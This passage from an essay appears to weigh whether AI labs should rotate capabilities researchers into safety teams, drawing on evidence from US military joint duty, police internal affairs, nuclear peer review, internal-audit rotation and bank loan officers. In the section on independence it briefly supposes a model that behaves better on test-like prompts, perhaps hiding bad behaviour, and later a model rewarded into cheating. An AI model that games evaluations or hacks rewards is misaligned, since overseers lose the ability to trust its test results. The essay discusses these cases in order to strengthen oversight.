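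By 1996, the standard tour for mid-ranking officers was three years. Kovach describes an exception for officers in combat specialties such as flying or submarines, who could leave their first joint post after two years if they were going to an operational job. The Navy could use this exception up to 240 times a year.

The minimum is now 22 months, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, so it has fallen by almost half for mid-ranking officers over four decades.

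The Pentagon had a reasonable case for shorter tours, since halving the tour doubles the number of officers who can pass through a fixed number of joint posts. But each officer then spends a larger share of the tour learning the job, and officers told GAO in 2002 that they often faced a steep learning curve. Anyone who left a 24-month post to attend the three-month course also missed an eighth of the tour, which is why many commands refused to let officers attend.

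This history suggests that a lab would also face pressure to shorten its stints, for similar reasons. If those stints lasted three months, the lab would have much less room to cut them than Congress had.

### Whether the services sent better officers

Kovach, a naval officer, tested whether the law had changed which officers took joint assignments. He examined the records of 5,295 Navy officers whom promotion boards considered for commander between 1988 and 1994. Of these, 417 had completed a joint tour. He judged an officer's quality by how many of their evaluation reports gave top marks on three measures: a recommendation for early promotion, a ranking in the top 1%, and the highest grade for suitability to command.

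Officers who completed their joint tour before October 1989 had received all three top marks on 81% of their reports as lieutenant commanders, the rank just below commander. For those who finished later, the figure was 97%. But the Navy was grading everyone more generously. By 1991–94, the average candidate had all three top marks on 96% of these reports, even though those marks officially placed an officer in the top 1%.

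Comparing candidates at the same boards largely removes this problem. At the 1988–90 boards, officers with early joint tours had top marks on 79% of their reports as lieutenant commanders, compared with 85% for candidates without a joint tour. At the 1991–94 boards, the figures were 97.1% for officers with later joint tours and 95.7% for the others. The Navy had gone from sending below-average officers on joint tours to sending average or slightly better ones. Inflated grades left almost no room for the final advantage to exceed 1.4 percentage points.

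Officers who had completed a joint tour also became more likely to be promoted. At the early promotion boards, 48% of them became commanders, compared with 65% of all candidates. At the later boards, the figures were 69% and 67%.

For officers who ran the Navy's surface ships, Kovach estimated that a joint tour reduced a typical officer's chance of promotion by 21 percentage points at the early boards, even when evaluation reports were equally good. By 1991–94, the estimated effect was a 9-point increase, but it was not statistically significant.

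The promotion targets may have produced some of this directly, because a board under pressure to promote joint officers will promote more of them even if they are no better than before. That pressure doesn't explain the evaluation reports as easily, since the boards don't write them.

The gains also stopped at commander. Among candidates for captain, the next rank up, 43% of those with a joint tour were promoted at the early boards and 45% at the later ones. The overall rate was 51% in both periods. This may be because the Navy still valued time at sea most when choosing senior officers.

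### What the auditors found in 2002

GAO checked how often all four services had met their promotion targets, counting each combination of service, rank and year separately.

| Group of officers | Targets met, 1988–1994 | Targets met, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Served on the Joint Staff | 63% | 92% |
| Joint specialists | 50% | 74% |
| Served in other joint posts | 50% | 71% |

The services clearly improved, but in all 14 years the Navy missed its target for promoting commanders in ordinary joint posts to captain. In 1988 it promoted 15% of them, compared with 46% of all its candidates for captain. By 2001 the gap had narrowed to 42% compared with 56%. Congress had worded the targets as expectations, and a service could evidently keep missing one for years.

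The targets also discouraged the services from naming joint specialists. Every officer with the title joined a group the service had to promote at a high rate, so officials became selective about awarding it. In December 2001, Congress relaxed the target for three years. In 2002, about 2,700 officers who met the requirements still lacked the title, and the Pentagon had begun awarding it to them.

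In 2001, joint specialists filled only 331 of the 808 critical posts. The most common reason for waiving the requirement for a specialist was that the commander thought someone else was better qualified. The commanders may well have been right, which would mean that the law reserved some posts for people with a qualification the work did not need.

Kovach reports that the Navy's selection boards approved 2,880 joint specialists in 1988 and 845 in 1989, accepting officers who had completed either the schooling or a joint job. The boards approved none in 1990. Thousands of officers therefore got the title without meeting both of the requirements that later applied.

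The record on waivers was more encouraging. In 1995, 49% of new generals and admirals won promotion through a waiver instead of joint experience. The share fell to 20% in 1999, then rose to about 25% in 2001. The Pentagon called the 2001 figure misleading without a breakdown by type of waiver, which it could not give GAO. It argued that many officers, such as doctors, had little need for joint experience.

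GAO reported that the Pentagon approved 185 open-ended "good of the service" waivers between 1989 and 2001, for 11% of promotions to general or admiral. It approved 25 in 1995 and three in 1999, and in 2000 the Secretary of Defense limited them to 10% of promotions a year. Between 1995 and 2000, the Marine Corps used these waivers for 19% of its new generals, while the Air Force used one waiver in total.

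Schooling was the weakest element of the system. In 2001, only a third of the officers in joint posts had completed both parts of the schooling. About 3,000 officers entered joint posts each year, but the three colleges that taught the second part had only 1,200 places in total. Even so, the main college had 154 empty seats that year, up from 12 in 1998, and the Navy left a third of its seats unfilled.

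A rule set by a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs made this worse by stopping the Joint Staff from sending officers on long courses once they had arrived. The chairman expected the services to send them beforehand, but the services did not, so many officers never went.

### What the officers thought

GAO also surveyed 557 officers in joint posts and held discussions with 513. It did not choose them at random, so their answers may not be representative. By 2002 about half of all mid-ranking officers had served in at least one joint post. Those in the discussions said they expected such orders and accepted them willingly. In the survey, 70% thought joint duty helped their careers at least moderately.

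This is a big change from the "way station" of 1982, and it shows that people can come to accept a compulsory posting as a normal part of a career. Officers in the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps most often said they valued the posting because it broadened their experience and knowledge, while Navy officers most often cited promotion and professional development.

Officers in every service said the main drawback of joint duty was time away from their own service. Many were willing to do it once but were reluctant to become joint specialists, in case the title led to repeated joint posts. A capabilities researcher might feel the same about safety work if she suspected that doing it well would lead the lab to keep assigning her to it.

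Officers also worried about being evaluated by outsiders. Kovach explains that a Navy pilot might choose an aviation staff job over a joint one so that the next selection board would see a report signed by someone from his own community. A good report from an Army general could count for less. Research managers deciding whether to promote a capabilities researcher might also give little weight to a safety lead's praise.

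Even for joint assignments, there is much less evidence about culture than about careers. Kovach studied which officers took these assignments and how their careers fared, while GAO studied mainly whether the services followed the rules. Neither compared officers' attitudes to the other services before and after a joint tour, though GAO did conclude that narrow loyalty to one's own service still prevailed 16 years after the Act.

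### Better joint operations and the credit for them

Supporters of the Act point to the military's performance in combat. In *Framing a Strategic Approach for Joint Officer Management* (2005), a study by the research organisation RAND, Thie, Harrell and colleagues wrote that the Act had forged a "cultural revolution" in the armed forces. They cited the 1991 Gulf War, Bosnia, Afghanistan and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as evidence that the joint force was effective. The Pentagon's personnel office sponsored the study, although the researchers also told the office that it needed a better plan for developing joint officers.

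Wills (2024) is much less impressed. In *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?*, he credits the 1991 victory to Cold War strategy, technology and tactics, and argues that the Act did not enable the United States to win in Afghanistan or Iraq. He also thinks officers now get fewer chances to lead units before they are candidates for admiral or general. Wills writes for a maritime think tank and wants to give the services more freedom, but even he would keep the Act's changes to operational command.

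The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* (2016) explains that the Act also altered command relationships, strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and changed joint procurement. These changes are a large part of why nobody can attribute military success to rotation alone. Orders now went from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the commander in the field, bypassing the service chiefs. A commander with clear authority over every unit in his region could get them to work together even if none of their officers had served a joint tour.

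The most popular example, the Gulf War, also came too early to show much effect from joint assignments. An officer who began a three-and-a-half-year joint tour when the Act became law in October 1986 would have finished in spring 1990, less than a year before the fighting began. The generals who ran the war had mostly risen under the old system. The new chain of command could take effect much sooner than a new generation of officers could rise to senior posts.

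There was also no comparison group, since all four services came under the Act at once. Counting the victory of 1991 in favour of joint duty would mean counting the later failures against it, and neither is good evidence. Rotation probably helped officers plan operations together, but we can't tell from these wars how much.

### Credit-hunting and the cost to each service

The most common complaint is that officers serve joint tours for the credit. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Task & Purpose that people can treat the requirements as "simply a 'box checking' exercise". An officer who learns little about the other services during 22 months in a qualifying post gets the same credit toward promotion as one who learns a great deal.

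Part of the difficulty is that posts on the official list vary in what they teach. *A Strategic Approach to Joint Officer Management* (Harrell, Thie and colleagues, 2009) used a 2005 survey to identify which jobs provided or required joint experience. The Pentagon was still trying to work this out about 20 years after the Act. A later version of the law, in the US Code's *Joint Officer Management*, also lets officers qualify through other assignments and experiences instead of a full joint tour. This is fairer to people who gain the experience elsewhere, but it gives officials more to interpret.

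Joint duty also takes time away from other assignments. RAND's *Rare Birds* asks whether the Air Force would accept some risk in preparing officers for its own senior posts to compete for the most important joint ones. It recommends improving the quality of joint experience as well as the amount. Many Navy officers thought their careers gave them too little practice in any one job even without a joint tour.

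The complaints about credit-hunting and short tours are related, because an officer who wants only the credit will prefer the shortest tour that earns it, and a service that wants its people back has no reason to object.

### The review in 2026

The Act turned 40 in October 2026. Eliason, who was retiring after nearly 16 years as editor of Joint Force Quarterly, marked the anniversary by calling it "easily the most important reform" of the US military in modern times. He also wrote that people still debate its success, that there are examples of both success and failure in recent wars, and that it should be judged by how well the joint force carries out its missions. He noted that Pentagon reformers were again discussing how to manage joint personnel.

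By then the Pentagon had begun to change how it judges officers. In May 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to consider "joint warfighting ability" in promotions. A week later Anthony Tata, the undersecretary for personnel, ordered work on a new test of analysis, communication and decision-making for officers seeking their first star as a general or admiral. On 22 September, Hegseth announced that eligible colonels and Navy captains would take it. The test will show how they handle a military problem and make decisions under pressure, according to *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026).

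Tata's memo described the test as an addition to the existing process, and Kuzminski sees it as an evolution of the present rules. In principle, the test addresses the box-ticking complaint because it measures what an officer can do instead of how long she served. A good test could also show whether officers with joint experience make better decisions than those without it, which 40 years of counting tours has not shown.

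But in a letter from the Office of Rep. Cisneros (2026), 15 members of Congress objected that a former officer would chair the committee designing a test for promotion to ranks above his own. They also said that Hegseth had removed or blocked 22 prospective one-star officers in the past year, seemingly at random and without explanation. If officers come to believe that promotion depends on a politician's preferences, they will see completing a joint tour as a less reliable way to earn it.

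### What carries over to an AI lab

The clearest lesson is that promotion rules can change who serves. The Navy stopped sending below-average officers to joint duty within a few years of the Act, and mid-ranking officers came to see the duty as useful. A lab that only ordered researchers to rotate could easily create its own "way station". If it also tied promotion to the rotation, it should expect managers to look for ways around the rules, as the services did.

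A lab would have more trouble enforcing such rules. Congress wrote the Act and had auditors who could count the waivers, whereas a lab would write its own rule, decide its own exceptions and probably publish neither. Promotion is also a stronger incentive in the armed forces, because a researcher who is passed over might get the job at a competitor, while an Army colonel who wants to be a general has no other employer to turn to.

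Joint duty also differs from a safety rotation in that it teaches officers from rival services to work as peers towards a shared goal. An Air Force planner may have to accept that Navy aircraft should fly a mission, but the mission still goes ahead, whereas safety work sometimes requires a researcher to delay or give up her own team's goal.

A lab could therefore copy the military's system successfully and improve only cooperation. A returning researcher might be much easier for the safety team to work with but still be unwilling to delay her own run until the tests were finished.

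## Working staff in safety posts: pilots, police and nuclear operators

Unlike officers on joint duty, who work with people from other services but don't have to judge them, some pilots, police officers and nuclear plant workers have to judge people in their own line of work. Most of these workers later go back to that work full time.

The argument for putting working staff in safety posts is that they know how people really do the job. A pilot knows which checks a crew is likely to skip when it is running late, and a narcotics detective knows how an officer might pocket some of the cash from a raid. But an overseer may have friends among the people she is checking, and she may need their help when she returns to her old job. A capabilities researcher on safety duty would likewise know the work and have friends among the colleagues she has to check.

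### Pilots who double as safety officers

In many American military flying units, the safety officer is one of the pilots. GAO's *National Guard Helicopters* (2023) describes this arrangement in the National Guard, the mostly part-time forces that back up the regular Army and Air Force. The Guard reported 298 non-combat helicopter accidents between fiscal years 2012 and 2021, which killed 28 of its members. Its safety officers brief their units, watch for hazards and record accidents, but the chain of command decides whether to accept the risk of a flight.

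A pilot who serves as a safety officer keeps flying, so the post is a collateral duty rather than a rotation. Safety officers told GAO that flying took up almost all their working time during the week and that they had some time for safety on training weekends. "They will not let you just be the safety guy," one said. They had little time to analyse hazards, check the quality of accident reports or ask crews about problems with a particular aircraft. Of two Air National Guard wings, one had a full-time chief of safety and the other a part-time one, and neither had the two flight safety officers it was supposed to have.

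The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) found that extra duties were taking time away from flying in all the services. Congress had created the commission after a run of serious crashes. The services had cut support staff and passed the paperwork to aircrew. One Army pilot said flying was 5% of his work and administration about 95%.

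According to the commission, these duties count more toward a pilot's promotion than flying does, and a Marine pilot recalled hearing in flight school that "your ground job is what gets you promoted". If the safety post is one of these ground jobs, an ambitious pilot has a good reason to take it, but not necessarily to do it well.

The post could even make her less safe in the air. The commission cites a 2007 study of strike fighter pilots, in which those who had flown 10 hours or less in the previous 30 days were three to four times as likely to have an unsafe incident as those who had flown 16 or more.

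Safety officers do seem to know things that outsiders might miss. One wrote to the commission that training the 23 junior pilots who had joined his unit would wear out the instructors, use up their own practice time, and delay training that senior pilots needed. It took someone who knew the unit to see how the new pilots would affect everyone else's flying. Similarly, a Guard safety official told GAO that problems specific to one type of aircraft were harder to understand without a safety assistant who had a background in it.

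This advantage shrinks when pilots have less experience. In 2018, the Air Force's F-16 course gave trainees a third fewer flying hours than it had in 2010.

There is less evidence about loyalty. GAO read investigators' accounts of 26 serious Army National Guard accidents, and 15 of the accounts cited overconfidence, complacency or indiscipline. Investigators often cited indiscipline when they suspected that a crew regularly broke the rules and got away with it. A safety officer who flew with such a crew might have kept quiet to protect friends, but might also have complained without result or been too busy flying to notice.

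Accident reports are just as ambiguous. The services' safety centres usually investigate the worst accidents, and local safety officials investigate the lesser ones. A specialist at one centre told the commission that about seven in ten reports on the worst accidents identify a human factor, such as fatigue or poor supervision, compared with three in ten for lesser accidents. Local officials may be reluctant to record a colleague's mistake, but the commission attributes the problem to inconsistent procedures and badly completed forms, and an investigator with little time will write a short report even when no friends are involved.

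People who know about a danger may also lack the means to remove it. A junior Marine told the commission that his unit was reusing disposable $5 filters because it had no money for new ones. He needed no safety training to see the danger, and a better safety officer could not have bought the filters. The Pentagon's safety oversight council lost the support of senior leaders and did not meet between fiscal year 2010 and July 2018. The commission proposed a new council reporting to the deputy secretary of defense, and wanted each service's head of safety to be a two-star officer.

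No study seems to have tested whether units with pilots as safety officers have fewer accidents than units with full-time specialists, or whether pilots fly more safely after holding the post. When GAO asked, neither the Army nor the Air National Guard had analysed whether full-time safety officers did better than part-time ones. The Air National Guard has since confirmed that its three helicopter units have funding for full-time safety staff. The Army expects to finish a staffing study in September 2028.

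### New York's internal affairs draft

An internal affairs investigator can end a colleague's career, so loyalty is a more obvious problem in policing. The New York Police Department formed its present Internal Affairs Bureau in 1993, after the Mollen Commission investigated corruption in the force. Earlier reforms were one-off measures, according to CSVR (2003), a South African research centre. The new approach treated corruption as a permanent risk of police work that needs constant attention.

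Few officers volunteered for the bureau, because their colleagues tended to distrust anyone who investigated other officers, and officers depend on each other for their safety. The department therefore began to draft people. *Internal Affairs Bureau Recruitment and Retention* (2005), by the city's independent monitor, the Commission to Combat Police Corruption, describes how the draft worked.

Sergeants and lieutenants who wanted any investigative job had to go before a panel, and internal affairs could choose from them before any other bureau. Some supervisors stopped applying because they feared ending up in internal affairs, which left other bureaus short of staff. The department then changed the rules so that the heads of three bureaus took turns choosing, with internal affairs going first in each round. The head of internal affairs could also draft officers from the list of those due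 for promotion to lieutenant.

Drafted officers served full time for at least two years, so their duty was much closer to a safety rotation than the pilots' arrangement is. They investigated complaints, questioned officers and ran integrity tests, staged situations that show whether an officer obeys the law. They also received extra training, some of it from outside agencies such as the FBI.

Officers posted to internal affairs could lose up to $15,000 a year, because the bureau makes few arrests and arrests generate much of the overtime in other bureaus. Pensions depended on pay in the final year of service, so a posting just before retirement could permanently reduce an officer's pension. Many officers also thought that two years away from their preferred work would damage their careers. To compensate, the department let those with good evaluations ask for a particular job afterwards and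 tried to grant the request. Some also got a permanent raise to the next rank's pay if they stayed another two years.

Internal affairs staff lost some overtime because they generally could not work at parades and similar events, where other officers could earn extra money. The restriction existed because they might later have to investigate someone they had worked beside.

The monitor judged the draft a success at recruitment. The draft gave internal affairs skilled officers, typically with excellent records, who would never have volunteered. But the success came partly from selection, since the bureau chose the best people from a group who mostly already wanted to be investigators. A lab that rotated all its capabilities researchers could not be selective.

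The draft also reduced the stigma of working in internal affairs. Other officers knew that most investigators had not asked to be there, so they held it against them less. Similarly, a researcher who looks for faults in her colleagues' models may seem disloyal or self-righteous if she volunteered, but less so if everybody has to take a turn.

The monitor interviewed about 40 former members of the bureau for its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001). Many had been unhappy about being drafted, partly because they feared that colleagues would call them rats. Most of these officers left with a very positive view of the assignment. Many interviewees felt they had become better investigators, and most said the assignment had not harmed their long-term relationships with other officers.

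However, the same officers had been eager to leave, and the monitor worried about the long-term effect on the bureau. The monitor recommended a three-year minimum, which the department did not adopt.

These interviews are encouraging about compulsory postings, but they provide little evidence about culture. The officers described their own experience, and they could have liked the posting without becoming less tolerant of corruption. Nobody seems to have checked whether former internal affairs officers reported more misconduct after returning to ordinary police work, or whether their new colleagues behaved better.

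No one compared drafted investigators with volunteers or outsiders to see who went easier on fellow officers. The monitor concluded in 2001 that the bureau was effective overall. Local prosecutors, who worked on cases with its investigators, complained about constant turnover. If investigators had often protected their friends, prosecutors would probably have complained about that too, though they might not have heard about cases that investigators quietly dropped.

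Knowledge of police work also did not prepare officers to supervise prosecutions. The 2001 report examined the office that prosecuted officers in disciplinary cases, which the department ran much like any other police bureau. Some of its senior supervisors were skilled police officers who lacked the legal training to supervise prosecutors. Staff often contacted witnesses too late, and many cases took a year or more to finish after charges were filed. The department defended the office by citing its conviction rate at trial, which had been between 77% and 86%. It later agreed to let the city's civilian complaint board prosecute the cases that the board had investigated.

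### Nuclear workers on loan

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It sends teams to review its members' plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this self-regulation through peer review. The companies oversee INPO, but they gave it the authority to press any of them to change.

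INPO has about 300 staff of its own and about 60 on loan from the industry, so roughly one in six of its people is on loan, according to an interview with Jeff Place, one of its senior executives (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). People move in both directions. Place worked at four nuclear plants before joining INPO as an evaluator, and was later loaned to an energy company to help run its reactors. He did not say how long loans last or whether an employee can refuse one.

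When reviewers find a serious weakness, INPO records it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to correct it. INPO also collects the same data from every plant, so managers can see how theirs compares. The regulator, not INPO, has the power to shut a reactor. But INPO's board consists of the chief executives of its member companies, so a plant manager has reason to worry that the company's chief executive will hear about a bad review.

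A worker on loan can see how several plants deal with a problem that her own plant handles badly, then take the best solution home. INPO tries something similar with executives by inviting a chief nuclear officer, the head of a company's nuclear operations, to its quarterly meetings on each plant's performance. After Chernobyl, the industry set up an international counterpart of INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO's *The value of member engagement in Atlanta Centre* says that attending the INPO meetings lets senior leaders take lessons back to their own organisations.

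These describe what INPO and WANO hope will happen. Place's figures cover the whole industry. Just under 70% of plants need only INPO's lightest level of attention, and INPO wants to raise that to 90% by 2030. INPO also wants to use the 2020s to halve the number of events that could lead to something worse, and the industry has beaten its target for every year so far.

INPO sets these targets and measures the results itself, so the improvement may be smaller than it seems. Even if it isn't, lending staff may have had little to do with it. A plant that repairs its pumps more promptly the year after a review might be responding to the written finding, to data showing that other plants do better, or to pressure from the regulator. Lending staff might also have helped, for example if the plant has a new maintenance manager who has just returned from INPO.

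Separating these effects would require comparing plants that lent many workers with plants that lent few but faced equally demanding reviews. There seems to be no published study that does this. Even that comparison could mislead, because a well-run plant can more easily spare good people.

Inspection and peer pressure probably explain more of the improvement than lending staff does. Reviews reach every member plant, while 60 people on loan are a tiny part of the industry's workforce. Reviews have also spread much further. WANO began its own in 1991, based on INPO's experience, and by early 2000 half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted one, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. This shows that operators will accept criticism from their peers, but it doesn't show that the criticism prevents accidents.

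Reviewers have a selfish reason to be honest about another company's plant because, as Place points out, a serious event at any nuclear plant causes trouble for the whole industry. An AI disaster at one lab would probably hurt the others too, but AI labs compete much more directly than electricity companies do. INPO already needs confidentiality agreements with some developers of new reactors, who want to protect their designs. A leading AI lab would be even less willing to let a rival's researcher inspect its training runs.

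The nuclear industry also gives outsiders a say alongside practitioners. INPO accredits plants' training programmes, and a five-member panel decides whether to renew each accreditation. Three members must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

### Whether knowledge outweighs loyalty

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by giving drafted police investigators and outsiders the same case files and comparing their conclusions. But some of the arrangements test a person's loyalty more than others.

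| Overseer | People overseen | When the overseer rejoins them | What a finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squadron safety officer | Pilots in the same unit | At once, having never left | A warning to the commander |
| Drafted police investigator | Officers across the department | After two years or more | Disciplinary or criminal charges |
| Nuclear worker on loan | Mostly staff at other companies' plants | Probably never | A written weakness that the plant has to correct |

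The squadron safety officer probably knows the people and equipment best, but has the least freedom to criticise. Yet safety officers complain about having too little time, not about conflicting loyalties. This may be because it is easier to tell an auditor that you are too busy than that you went easy on a friend.

Loyalty can also be a reason to speak up. A safety officer who ignores a reckless crew may lose friends in a crash, or be on board herself. Police officers have less of this incentive to report corruption, since the victims are usually members of the public. Capabilities researchers are more like the police, because the people harmed by an unsafe model would usually be outside the lab.

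The benefit of practitioners' knowledge therefore seems most likely to outweigh the risk from their loyalty when they judge people they won't soon rejoin. The nuclear arrangement best meets this condition. New York's partly met it by keeping investigators away from other officers for two years, and the absence of complaints about favouritism is modest evidence in its favour.

A lab could copy some of this by having each researcher on a safety stint test models that her own team did not build. She would still recognise a suspicious jump in a score, and she wouldn't have to embarrass her own manager. But teams within a lab are less independent than two power companies, because they share executives and release dates, and a delay to one team's model can hold up another's. Her stint would also be far shorter than a New York investigator's. She would return to her old team after three months,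 possibly before the lab had decided what to do about the problems she found.

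## What rotation does to the safety team's independence

Suppose a capabilities researcher on a safety rotation is testing another team's model, and the research executive who wants it released will also approve her next raise. The model behaves slightly better on prompts that look like tests than on prompts that look like ordinary use. It may be concealing bad behavior during tests, or the difference may be noise. She could recommend delaying the release for two weeks to find out, or she could write that the question deserves further study and let the release go ahead. Because the evidence is weak, either would be an honest response, and the prospect of a raise could influence which one she chooses.

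A rotating researcher's conflict of interest can matter even if she doesn't lie or notice the pressure. Safety findings are often uncertain, so a slight preference for the convenient reading can tip many small decisions. Permanent safety staff also want their company to do well, and may own shares in it, but a safety manager usually judges their work. Testing another team's model lets the researcher avoid embarrassing her own manager, but it doesn't protect her from pressure from the executives above both teams.

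Rotation can also leave the safety team knowing less. If a team has 12 posts and everyone serves for three months, a new person arrives about once a week and the average member has been there for six weeks. People who have worked on a model for a year can easily explain away an odd result to someone who has spent six weeks learning to look for one. If nine of the 12 posts are permanent, a newcomer arrives only once a month and has plenty of experienced colleagues to ask. So the fourth premise, that rotation does not weaken the safety team, is much more plausible when most posts are permanent than when they all rotate.

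### Companies that rotate their internal auditors

The closest measured evidence comes from internal audit, the unit that checks a company's own books and controls, such as whether one employee can both create a supplier and approve payments to it. Most Fortune 500 companies systematically move people out of internal audit and into operational management, according to a 2009 report by the Institute of Internal Auditors. This appeals to companies because a future manager who has inspected the warehouses and the payroll knows how the company works.

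Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, interviewed 11 chief audit executives, who run internal audit units, and two chairmen of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. They used the interviews to build a framework of how rotating internal auditors might affect the accounts and what might limit any damage, then tested it on archival data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality than companies that did not, meaning their accounts were a less reliable guide to their finances.

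This is observational evidence against the fourth premise. Companies chose whether to rotate their auditors, and one that treats internal audit as a training post may have cared less about auditing to begin with, so its accounts might have been just as poor with permanent staff. "Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the difference could be small.

Christ and colleagues' more useful result for a lab is that several compensating controls, which are safeguards that offset a known weakness, could reduce the harm. These included consistent leadership or supervision of the audit unit, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. The researchers advised companies that rotate their auditors to have such controls in place.

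These controls probably address different problems. A long-serving head of audit makes up for what newcomers don't know, because she remembers what went wrong last time and can tell them which explanations to distrust. An audit committee helps with the conflict of interest, because an auditor can take it a finding that her future boss would rather not hear. A lab could copy both by keeping a permanent head of safety and letting safety staff report directly to a committee of its board.

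AI labs would find it harder to copy direction by management. Executives who sign a company's accounts can face legal trouble if the accounts are wrong, so many of them want their auditors to find mistakes. A research executive directing safety tests has a release date to meet and may face no comparable penalty for missing a danger, so more direction from her could make the conflict of interest worse.

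A lab's rotation would also compare poorly with internal audit's in where people go afterward. Auditors move on to management jobs in various parts of the company, while a researcher on safety duty goes straight back to the group whose models she has been testing.

Evidence from outside auditors suggests that losing experience does harm even without a conflict of this kind. An audit partner is the senior accountant at an independent firm who leads the audit of a client. In 2002, Congress cut the time a partner could stay with one client from seven years to five, and lengthened the required break afterwards from two years to five. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (2014) found lower reporting quality in the United States after a change of partner. A new partner isn't planning to join the client's finance department, so the more likely explanation is that she doesn't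 yet know the client well. The evidence is limited because American companies had not been publishing their partners' names, so the researchers had to infer when a partner changed.

### Why an auditor needs both skill and independence

A capabilities researcher's technical skill may not make up for her divided loyalties. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) argues that an audit unit needs both competence, the ability to find misstatements, and independence, the willingness to report them. The study surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies about the 2009 financial year. It measured competence by the average hourly cost of the unit's staff, and independence partly by whether the audit committee or management had more influence over the unit.

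The study then compared these answers with abnormal accruals, the part of the gap between a company's reported profits and its cash flow that its business does not readily explain. The results suggested that skill and independence each help only when the other is present.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety team spots 60% of serious problems and pushes half of those hard enough for the lab's leaders to take notice. The leaders then hear about 30% of all serious problems. Now suppose rotation raises the share the team spots to 80%, but the rotating researchers are more hesitant, so the team pushes only 30% of its findings that hard. The leaders then hear about 24%, so the team is less useful even though it finds more problems.

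The hourly cost of staff is a crude measure of competence, since expensive people can be bad at their jobs. But the study measured independence more carefully than earlier research, which had often just checked whether the unit formally reported to the audit committee. In an earlier survey that it cites, 96% of heads of internal audit said that theirs did. A reporting line that nearly every unit has can't explain why some units are more independent than others, and the researchers suspected that it was sometimes ceremonial. Likewise, we would learn more about the independence of OpenAI's safety teams from knowing who sets their budget and who can overrule their findings than from knowing that they now report to a research executive.

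The study names two other threats to independence. Heavy use of outside contractors can make the company's own auditors worry about their jobs. And when internal audit is used as a training ground for managers, auditors who hope to join management may be reluctant to report problems that would annoy it.

### The auditors' own safeguards

The risk is greatest when the head of the unit is also on rotation. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013) describes training programmes that put promising finance employees in charge of internal audit for three to five years and then return them to finance. Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, said that some of these rotating heads had been excellent agents of change because they brought a fresh perspective. But he worried that a rotating head would eventually make a colossal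 error, deliberately or not, because of their relationship with the chief financial officer.

Chambers proposed five safeguards. The audit committee should understand the risks and help choose and evaluate the head of audit. It should look especially closely at how she audits the department she came from and expects to rejoin. She should report to someone outside that department if possible. The terms of the posting should discourage her from returning there, and the posting should last at least five years.

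A lab could adopt the first three fairly easily. For example, a board committee could help evaluate the researchers on safety duty, and ask a second person to repeat any test a researcher ran on a model from her own division.

The last two would defeat the purpose of a safety rotation, which is supposed to return the researcher to her old team within months. The auditors' association would regard both the return and the short posting as dangers. A lab therefore can't copy all the rules for rotating auditors, and has to protect its safety team by limiting what researchers on safety duty can decide.

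But these safeguards were written for heads of audit, and a junior auditor who spends two years checking invoices has less power to hide a scandal. A lab could make the same distinction by never filling the top safety job through rotation. Even permanent heads of audit can have weak independence. Chambers pointed out that one who reports to the finance chief is in effect auditing her own boss. In the institute's survey of 554 internal audit managers in North America, 37% said their head of audit reported administratively to the chief financial officer, compared with 33% who named the chief executive.

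### Loan officers who expected a successor

There is also good evidence that rotation can make people more honest. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer managed loans to a set of small and medium-sized firms, recommended how much to lend to each, and rated every month how likely each was to repay, from 1 (safest) to 5. Officers were also supposed to keep their borrowers in good shape, so giving a bad rating partly meant admitting that they had done their own job badly.

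Under the bank's policy, an officer should deal with the same firm for no more than three years. Because she took on firms at different times, she might be about to hand over one borrower but have years left with another. This let Hertzberg and colleagues separate the effect of an approaching handover from changes in the wider economy. They used Argentina's public credit registry to compare her ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms at the same time.

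During an officer's first two years with a borrower, her ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms she rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms she rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was imminent, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default, and her ratings were no longer too optimistic.

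The threat of a handover seems to have been enough to improve ratings, because they improved in the third year even for borrowers who kept the same officer. A second set of ratings, computed from financial statements and repayment records, did not show this pattern, so the firms themselves had probably not changed. The bank also paid more attention to the officers' ratings when deciding how much to lend.

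Hertzberg and colleagues explain this through officers' careers. They had no data on pay, so they measured each officer's standing by the loans the bank entrusted to her. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. But if she kept quiet and her successor exposed the bad news, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor lost nothing by reporting it within six months of taking over, because nobody blamed her for the state of the loan.

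The successors' ratings were about as accurate as those of the officers they replaced, so they do not seem to have invented problems to look clever. Rotation made no difference to the reporting of the oldest quarter of officers, perhaps because their reputations were already established. The prospect of a colleague looking through their work might likewise have no effect on a lab's most famous researchers.

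### Why rotation corrupts some checks and improves others

The bank and the audit units both rotated staff, with opposite effects on their willingness to report bad news. Their career incentives differed: a loan officer who reported honestly protected herself from the successor who would soon read her files, while an internal auditor who did so risked offending the managers she hoped to join. Rotation seems to encourage honesty when it brings in someone new to review the work, and to discourage it when it makes the checker's next job depend on the people she checks.

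A safety rotation would do some of each. When a capabilities researcher leaves for safety duty, a colleague takes over her experiments. If she chose the reward that taught a model to cheat, she may have been slow to mention the cheating, but the handover gives her a reason to write it down before someone else finds it. The loan officers were in the same situation. Supporters of rotation rarely mention this possible benefit.

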